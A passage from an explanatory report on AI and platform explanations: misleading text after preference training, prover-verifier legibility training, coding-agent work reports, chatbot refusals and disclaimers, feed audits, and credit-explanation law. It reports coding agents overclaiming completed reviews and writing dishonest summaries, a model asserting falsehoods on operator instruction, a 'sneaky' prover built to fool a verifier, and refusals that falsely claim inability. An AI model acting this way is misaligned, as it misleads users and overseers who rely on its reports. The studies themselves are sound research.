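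An AI judge also looked for four kinds of misleading text in the shop tests and in two other sets, one covering 100 assistant roles and the other politics. The table shows how much more common each kind became after preference training, apparently in percentage points. The last column instead shows the effect of telling various models to reason step by step before answering.

| Kind of text | Shop | Assistant roles | Politics | Step-by-step prompting |
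|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent text without substance | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 | More |
| Misleading true statements: a fund's past returns without its risks | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 | More |
| Vague qualifiers: "may help" in "some cases" | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 | Less in most models |
| Unverified claims: assertions without evidence | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 | Mixed |

These categories are less reliable than the counts of false product claims. The judge matched the majority view of human raters 70% to 90% of the time, but individual raters barely agreed with one another. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop.

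After training, misleading true statements were associated with the worst purchases, and the associated loss was nearly twice as large as before training. Empty rhetoric was not significantly associated with purchase quality. A shopper may ignore praise for a phone's "style" but act on a true statement that leaves out the phone's main defect.

Step-by-step prompting had its clearest effect on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, whose empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 points and misleading true statements by 11.5. Training can't explain these increases, since only the instructions changed. All four kinds of misleading text also increased when models were told to serve both a company's interests and the user's.

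Related tests of a newer model gave mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task. But it is more likely to obey an operator's instructions to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. The card compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

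### Training for answers that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its explanations unreadable, even though this should remove the incentive to persuade. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school maths problems. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

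OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many mistakes with solutions written after the training as with those written before it. The reward did not depend on how easy the solutions were to follow, so nothing stopped them from becoming harder to follow.

The researchers then trained the model, the "prover", against a much smaller one, the "verifier". The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. The verifier then learned from both kinds of solution, which made old tricks less effective in the next round. Real models can only approximate the ideal result, which has two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them.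 Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover wrote it.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution got 36 by miscalculating 5 × 9. A later one got 75 by multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three. All its arithmetic was correct, and a hurried reader might not notice the wrong multiplier.

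After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as solutions written before training, and the model solved more problems than before. But it improved only half as much as it did when training rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of performance a "legibility tax". Their method also needs problems with known answers, so it would be harder to apply to advice or to explanations of a loan decision.

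In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver to get answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They acknowledge that the older method may have done badly partly because its model couldn't reason before writing its solution. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

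Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, even if it doesn't show how the solver reached that answer. Such a translation could help someone check a maths answer, but it wouldn't show a loan applicant what had influenced a decision.

Other training projects aim for faithfulness in the fuller sense. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) built training examples around the word that appeared to influence a model's answer most. Perfectly faithful explanations weren't available, so these examples were meant to be more faithful than the model's own. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) set out to teach models to describe their internal representations and mechanisms.

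### Dense writing in recent models

Developers and users have noticed difficult writing in current models too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Users often don't see this text, but some complain about what they do see. A software user writing on slhck.info (2026) quotes Claude's phrase "a hung study can't wedge the deep-link" and says that asking for plain English doesn't always help. This is only one complaint, so it doesn't show how common such writing is.

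Kirchner and colleagues' experiment makes training for correct answers a plausible cause, but comparing successive Claude models can't confirm it because they differ in too many ways. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training, and that suppressing this awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks. This is more direct evidence that grading can influence a model's writing, though the change may not have involved jargon.

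Dense writing can also arise without any new training. In *FS-Researcher* (2026), an AI agent wrote denser, more technical reports when it had collected more notes. A further pass to explain terms and add context raised the readability score only from 51.66 to 51.92, so it's unclear whether readers would notice.

### Coding agents' reports on their own work

An agent's report can also mislead in plain language. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

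Models can improve on some forms of this problem. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic asked Claude models to summarise coding sessions with failed tests and unfinished features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the newer Fable 5. Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers, so training on human preferences doesn't make dishonest summaries inevitable.

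Even an honest report may leave out what its reader needs. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much readers could learn about the state of 37 coding tasks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7% of the facts, while readers with only the agent's reports recovered 52.0%. When readers of the reports missed a fact, it was most often because the reports mentioned it in too little detail. The agents could answer 93.6% of the questions, so a supervisor could get much of this information by asking, but only after realising there was something to ask about.

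Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That figure doesn't by itself show a fault, since reports have to leave some actions out, and it was no different in sessions that later needed human correction. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it had done.

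These studies measure misleading reports but don't vary the agents' training, so they can't establish whether preference training caused the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that reports state what each action established and what still needs checking, a remedy that doesn't depend on the cause. In one case, an agent reduced a code-checking tool's output to a line giving the number of files checked, 236. That line shows that the check ran, but not that the files passed. No one has tested whether reports that make this distinction would help people make better decisions.

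## Stock refusals and disclaimers: what chatbots write and how users react

Chatbots also use stock text to decline requests and to warn people not to rely on their answers. Researchers have learned a lot about how people feel about this text, but less about whether it helps them understand anything.

### The reasons chatbots give for refusing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 model setups, which included four models tested both with and without reasoning. The models refused 77% of the requests. An AI judge then sorted the refusals by the main reason given.

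| Stated reason | Share of refusals | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Inability | 1% | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." |
| Policy | 6% | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." |
| Ethics | 70% | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." |

The judge chose the same reason as human annotators in 72 of 77 test cases. When a refusal gave several reasons, the judge usually counted only the one nearest the words of refusal, so the table doesn't show the total number of times each reason appeared.

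The older models mostly refused without giving a reason. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, and nearly three quarters of those used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals.

An ethical reason can help the user understand why a request was refused. When someone asked Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for a fake login page, it replied that such a page would be used for phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). But a general moral statement like "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect" could go into almost any refusal, so the user doesn't learn what was wrong with this request. Such statements appeared in 17% to 25% of refusals by Alibaba's Qwen3 models, 12% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 4% or less of those by every other model.

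Refusals have also become less apologetic. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Users lose no information when the apology is dropped. The moral criticism is harder to judge, because most of these requests were harmful and a refusal that says so may be accurate. But the models also criticised the request in about 40% of their refusals on suicide and self-harm. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude in such cases.

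### When the stated reason is false

One of the examples that Li and colleagues used to instruct their judge came from Zephyr, a small older model. When asked for the code of a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as a useful one, Zephyr replied that it was "not capable of writing code", although it could write simple programs. It then outlined how a malicious developer might build a Trojan horse, so the reply was misleading about the model's abilities and did little to prevent misuse.

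False claims of inability seem to be rare now, but they can do more harm than a bare refusal. If a chatbot that isn't allowed to give legal advice falsely says it can't open a user's contract, the user may spend an hour converting the file instead of looking for a lawyer.

It is harder to tell whether a policy or ethical reason that a model gives for refusing is the true one. Developers' rules partly reflect ethical judgements, so a model that has learned to refuse something could cite either policy or ethics. Li and colleagues classified what the models wrote but did not test whether it was faithful. GPT-3.5's unreliable account of why it refused to explain how to make napalm is a reason to doubt such explanations.

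### How people react to a reason

People dislike unexplained refusals. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues found that people considered brief refusals more frustrating than more informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether giving a reason for a refusal still helps when refusals are frequent. Each of the 599 participants read 18 general-knowledge questions with an AI's responses, of which none, two or four were refusals. Half of the remaining responses were correct and half were false. Some participants saw a reason with each refusal, either that the AI had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

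Giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two refusals. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

Neither reason was true. The questions had known answers, and the researchers had instructed the models to refuse, then rotated the two reasons across the questions. The reasons raised satisfaction even though they were unrelated to why the AI had refused, so the higher satisfaction can't be a sign that people understood the refusals better.

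Nahar and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker with four refusals because explanations can't make up for a system that keeps failing to answer. But people who saw four refusals also read each reason twice, instead of once as with two refusals, so they may have tired of the refusals or noticed that the reasons were stock text, as the theory of boilerplate would predict. An experiment could separate these two possibilities by giving a different reason for each of the four refusals.

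Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Preference training may therefore reward a model for guessing instead of refusing. Participants rated the AI's other answers as equally accurate whether or not it had refused to answer any questions.

Refusals did limited damage, though, as participants' overall rating of the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants also had nothing at stake, whereas someone asking about a medicine might prefer a refusal to a false answer, at least after learning that it was false.

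### Refusals that look like answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways a chatbot can respond to a request that might be harmful: refuse flatly, refuse with a reason, offer something related, comply fully or comply partially. Partial compliance means giving general information without the details someone would need to act on it.

In the experiment, 480 people each judged eight responses while imagining either a harmless or a malicious motive for the request. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The motive made almost no difference to participants' reactions. They liked full compliance best even when they imagined a malicious motive, so their preferences are a poor guide to what a chatbot should refuse. Partial compliance came second, with less than half the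 negative reactions of a flat refusal.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance. They designed their partially compliant responses to be "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and to contain no statement of refusal, so a user who doesn't realise that the chatbot is withholding information may think the vague answer is all there is to know. A flat refusal is more annoying, but the user knows to look elsewhere.

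Some users notice when a chatbot disguises a refusal, and resent it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in mental health conversations and interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. One user had learned to recognise the "boilerplate language" of a refusal hidden inside paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She found flat refusals shaming, but came to prefer them because she could recognise them. She thought newcomers might find disguised refusals gentler, which may be why those did well with people who saw each kind only once.

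The same user liked a message from the companion app Replika, an apology saying that the app was still learning how to talk about the topic. Users generally preferred wording that attributed the refusal to the system's limits rather than to something the person had done. But if the real cause is a company rule, this kinder wording is false, and the user may wait for the app to learn to discuss a topic that its developer has decided to keep off limits.

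A chatbot can be open about refusing part of a request and still be useful. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied, 55% offered help with something else, and 39% immediately provided substantial alternative information. Li and colleagues connect this with "safe completion", an approach from 2025 that trains models to meet the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. But developers' training may not always encourage such responses, since the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested undervalued partial compliance.

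### General warnings and cues about a particular answer

Unlike a refusal, a disclaimer comes with an answer. The simplest kind is a fixed warning that appears under every answer, right or wrong, and so contains no information about any particular one. Other cues, such as a confidence score or highlighting on doubtful words, vary with the answer.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared the two kinds. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT logic questions and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

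One group saw the advice alone. A second also saw a fixed warning below it that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the model's lower-confidence words highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw the model's argument without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
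|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Fixed warning | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people reject more wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject more right advice. Only the fixed warning significantly improved the ratio on the logic questions (p = 0.04), and it did not do so on the jar photographs. The improvement is surprising because the warning contained no information about the particular answer. Perhaps it reminded people to check, which is easier with a logic question than with a photograph of a jar.

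I wouldn't conclude from this that fixed warnings work. Bo and colleagues compared three kinds of help with the plain advice, on the logic questions and on three versions of the estimation measure. That makes a dozen comparisons, so one result at p = 0.04 could easily be chance. Participants also saw the warning only four times, and the researchers expect people to start ignoring it, as hospital staff learn to ignore frequent false alarms.

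The highlighting wasn't an ideal alternative either. It marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, but a word can have a low probability because the sentence could have been phrased differently, even if the claim isn't doubtful.

### What people make of a confidence label

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested cues about particular answers on a much larger scale. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a confidence percentage, links to sources, a combination of these, or no cue.

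The cues had small effects, and often no clear effect compared with showing nothing. People who saw a high-confidence cue rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a low-confidence cue rated it at 3.62. Whether the answer was actually right made almost the same difference, with right answers rated at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62.

The effects of the different cues disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, as one would expect, since they no longer had to guess. A more serious limitation is that Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence labels to both right and wrong answers. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to a confidence label, but not whether an accurate label would help them. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that it would. Warren and colleagues also didn't test a general warning, so their results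 don't show whether cues about a particular answer are better than a general warning.

In interviews with eight AI users, some took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Even an accurate figure of 85% can backfire if it persuades someone that the checking is done, so the label needs to state what the number measures.

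### Are fewer medical disclaimers a loss?

Explicit medical disclaimers have become much rarer in models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

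The study reports a similar fall in the share of medical image answers with disclaimers, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't match its results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The average across the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023, but a smaller one than reported.

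The count also leaves out advice to see a doctor, which many people would consider a disclaimer. The researchers accessed the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any permanent notice in the chatbot apps that patients use.

Sharma and colleagues consider the decline in disclaimers dangerous because models sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and patients may mistake their answers for advice a clinician has approved. In the image tests, more accurate models added fewer disclaimers, but the researchers argue that even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. They want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is.

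One argument against disclaimers is that the old ones did little. Even in 2022, they were poorly distributed across topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Disclaimers can also be patronising. One man told Tang and colleagues that when he mentioned feeling more tired after a drink as he got older, the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see a doctor. He compared the reply to the advice on headache pill labels to see a doctor after three days, which he thought nobody follows.

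Neither side has tested whether losing these disclaimers changes what patients do. But a fixed disclaimer can't help readers tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, both answers about labetalol ended by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional, although the wrong one gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose. People were somewhat more sceptical of medical answers than of the others, but showed no sign of being better at telling the right dose from the wrong one. A sentence telling them to compare the dose with the one on their prescription would have given them a way to find the error.

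## Audits and legal rulings on live services

Most people can't check the reason a service gives them because they don't have the operator's records, and few remember everything they have watched, liked or bought. Researchers can check some reasons by controlling an account, while regulators and courts can demand the records.

### How an outsider audits an explanation

The usual method is a sockpuppet audit, in which software runs an account and imitates a user. The researchers decide everything the account does, so they know its full history. They let it browse, collect the reason the service gives for showing each item, and compare the reasons with the history. If an account has never commented but the service displays "You commented on similar videos", the reason is false.

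This method detects a false reason only when the account's history contradicts it. Suppose an account has liked ten cooking videos and watched them all to the end. If the service attributes its next cooking recommendation to the likes, that reason fits the history, but the watching may have mattered more.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, developed a technique for copying one TikTok account's viewing history to several new accounts, which TikTok's feed then treated alike. Researchers can make each copy behave differently and see what changes. Kaplan and colleagues used the copies to test the controls that users have over the feed, but the technique could also be used to test explanations. If one copy kept liking cooking videos, another stopped, and both still received equally many, the likes would probably not be the reason for those recommendations.

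Software accounts also behave less naturally than people do. Some researchers instead ask real users to donate their histories, which EU law entitles them to request from the platform. These histories are realistic, but researchers can't control what the users did.

### TikTok's reasons for showing a video

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, audited the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. They compared accounts that liked videos, shared them or followed other users with accounts that did none of these. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), in many cases the reasons were very generic, such as that the video was popular in the user's country, or cited something the account hadn't done, such as commenting on a similar video.

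A generic reason may still be true. Mosnar and colleagues cite another audit that found TikTok personalised only about 30% to 50% of the videos in its feed. Popularity could be the real reason it showed some of the others. But that explanation would apply to every viewer in the country, and it doesn't tell them how to get different videos.

A false reason can do more harm. A viewer who has never commented, but wants fewer videos about dieting, may read that they appear because of past comments. The viewer may then decide to avoid commenting, which can't help.

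Mousavi and colleagues' method of collecting data may have affected some of their results. According to Kaplan and colleagues, it involved using the Share button to get each video's address. Kaplan and colleagues avoided the button because TikTok might treat a click on it as a sign of interest. Such clicks could explain why TikTok would wrongly cite sharing as a reason for showing a video, but not why it would wrongly cite comments.

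### Facebook's ad explanations

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, studied the explanations behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. They ran their own ad campaigns, which let them compare the targeting they had requested with what Facebook told the people who saw the ads. According to Privacy International's summary of the study, the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

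If an advertiser targets people over 30 who like sailing and have recently moved house, an explanation that mentions only their age is true but can mislead, because it leaves out what most of them would want to know.

The same design would reveal less today. Facebook's owner, Meta, has moved towards letting AI choose who sees an ad, partly because privacy changes such as Apple's restricted the data it could use. Even a complete list of the advertiser's choices might no longer explain why an ad reached a particular person.

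### What users see now, and how quickly audits date

Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X now offer some explanation of why a user is seeing a post or an ad. When TikTok announced its tool, it attributed recommendations to "a combination of factors based on your activity on our app" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*). That description is hardly more informative than the invented caption about the boat film, although the tool does give reasons for individual videos.

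TikTok users can also influence their feed directly. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting, marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal. But users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to find this option. Once accounts stopped using it and started watching the topic again, the topic dominated many of their feeds as before. For a viewer who wants a different feed, an explanation that pointed to this option would be more useful than one about a video's popularity.

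The reasons TikTok gives may have changed since Mousavi and colleagues collected them. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months trying to reproduce earlier audits of what influences the feed, and the site had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software. In their main test, each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, alongside a control account. An earlier audit had found that following other users influenced the feed most, but in January and February 2025 watching a video had the most influence. Choosing a different measure could also produce completely different findings.

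Mosnar and colleagues then requested TikTok's own data on their accounts. It suggested that in some tests their likes and follows had not affected the feed. The follow button also didn't seem to work on the website, even for ordinary users. Researchers could therefore misjudge explanations if they compare them only with what their software clicked.

None of this refutes the audit of TikTok's explanations, because Mosnar and colleagues used some of its measures but did not repeat the audit. An account that never commented also has no comments for TikTok to ignore or lose. But results from 2024 can't show how often TikTok gives false reasons now.

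### The European ruling on jargon

An audit can expose a bad explanation, but only a law can make an operator give a better one. The main European ruling on what an operator must explain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A phone company refused an Austrian customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them.

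Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It refused to say more, citing a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough for her to understand the score, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she went to court again.

The second court also noted that the information CK had received suggested her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. The "equal weighting" explanation was technical and uninformative, and it may not even have described the calculation that counted against her.

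The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The operator must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This applies however complex the system is. In this report's terms, the explanation must be both faithful and comprehensible.

A court-appointed expert in Vienna recommended giving CK the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also recommended showing her a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself to satisfy the law. People need the explanation so that they can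 give their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do with a formula they don't understand, even an accurate one.

The Court suggested that a national court could instead find a what-if explanation sufficient, one that tells people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. An operator can check such an explanation by rerunning the model with the changed data, although people may still read too much into it.

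The judgment settles what the law requires. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Austrian court must decide the outcome of CK's case.

### The AI Act's separate right

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates another right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

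Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems. Anyone who wants to use Article 86 now would need to check whether a postponement affects it. The GDPR right doesn't depend on that date.

### The American rule against boilerplate

The United States has required lenders to give specific reasons for denying credit since long before they used machine learning. According to the legislative history of a 1976 law, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the purpose was to tell applicants, for instance, that they had recently changed jobs or already owed too much, rather than only that they didn't meet the lender's standards.

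Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal (*§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or the applicant's failure to reach the required score. It may leave the reasons out of the first letter, but must then tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

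The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it seems odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must mention it in the letter, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The same interpretation also permits some unhelpful letters. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". As with the importance chart for disease risk, readers may assume a direction that the text doesn't give.

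The CFPB applied these principles to AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce the law. The 2022 circular confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they use complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with the sample refusal form in Regulation B, which includes a checklist of common reasons. Lenders may use the form, but they can't tick the nearest reason if the true one isn't listed.

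Under the CFPB's 2023 circular, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a specific enough reason, even if the lender thinks the profession predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB supported this second example with a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced limits partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

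### What remains of the American rule

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons, including a wish to reduce the burden on companies and its plans to enforce less. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and did not identify any error in the two circulars.

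Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the law and Regulation B. The CFPB's circulars were not binding themselves. Their withdrawal removes the agency's examples of how the duty applies to AI and gives lenders less reason to fear action from the agency. Other authorities can still enforce the law, and in some cases consumers can sue. In 2025, the National Consumer Law Center published an article with advice on using the withdrawn documents in court.

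Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the main changes, which concern the definition of discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons is not among them.

Banks' advisers still treat that duty as binding. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good credit score and a steady income. The bank doubted the income would continue and wondered whether to cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status". The journal advised against both because neither was the actual reason, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. A person could easily have ticked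 "insufficient income" on a form, so AI isn't the only source of misleading reasons.

Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to tell customers when AI affects decisions about them (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. This should help people find errors, but a complete list could make it hard to spot the few facts that mattered. According to the official interpretation of Regulation B, giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

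### One refusal in three versions

Suppose the applicant from the first example lives in the EU, owes €2,700 on a card with a €3,000 limit, has had credit for 14 months, and has applied for credit four times in the past six months. A bank's software refuses the loan without human involvement. The bank could explain this in three ways:

| Version | What the applicant reads |
|---|---|
| Jargon | "Ensemble score 0.38, below calibrated cutoff. Top negative attributions: revolving utilisation, file thickness, inquiry velocity." |
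| Boilerplate | "After careful consideration, we cannot approve your application because it does not meet our lending criteria." |
| Plain explanation | "Our software gave your application a score that was too low for this loan. It used your card balance, your payment history, the length of your credit record and your recent credit applications. The main reason was your card balance, which is €2,700 out of a limit of €3,000. If you had owed €1,500 or less, and nothing else had been different, we would have approved the loan. Your short credit record and your four recent applications also lowered the score, but changing either of them alone would not have changed the result. You can correct your data, ask a person to review the decision, or tell us why you disagree." |

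The boilerplate would not meet legal requirements in either the United States or the EU. Regulation B expressly rules out citing the lender's own standards, and the GDPR requires the bank to explain how it used the applicant's data.

The jargon version would fail in the EU because an ordinary applicant couldn't understand it. Whether it would fail under American law is less clear. The sentence about the score would not be enough, but the three factors are specific and may be accurate, and the lender doesn't have to explain how they affected the result. An applicant could still object to the wording, because Regulation B separately requires written disclosures to be clear.

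The plain explanation should satisfy the European ruling if it is true. The bank would have to rerun the model with a balance of €1,500 to confirm that the result changes. If it instead asked a language model to write a convincing letter, the letter might read just as well but give the wrong threshold. The explanation also describes only the past decision, so an applicant who pays off the card and then loses their job may still be refused.

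### Trade secrets, gaming and complex scores

Operators object that explanations could reveal trade secrets. The Court of Justice accepted that this concern can be legitimate, but it requires an operator that claims a trade secret to show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

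This compromise lets an authority or court, not just the operator, check whether the explanation matches the calculation, provided it has the time and skill to do so. Many useful explanations reveal little about the model anyway. The plain letter discloses one threshold for one applicant, which isn't enough for a competitor to reconstruct the model, though thousands of such letters might reveal more.

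Another objection is that people will game the system. If a bank reveals that applicants with two savings accounts score higher, people can open a second account without becoming any more likely to repay. The score then predicts repayment less accurately, and the bank may refuse reliable borrowers or charge them more. What-if explanations make this easier because they show exactly what to change.

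The objection to giving reasons is much weaker when the applicant's change really reduces the risk. An applicant who pays €1,200 off a card owes less and can better handle an emergency, so the bank should want people to respond to its letter this way. Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because telling criminals which pattern exposed them would help them avoid it. The case for withholding reasons therefore depends on which factors the model uses, and a lender whose factors are easy to fake may need better factors as well as more secrecy.

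The hardest objection to answer is that a complex score may not have a few clear reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows more than one way to choose them. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. In the following invented example, a higher number of points is better and the pass mark is 72:

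| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 20 | 32 | 35 |
| Length of credit record | 15 | 18 | 35 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 76 | 100 |

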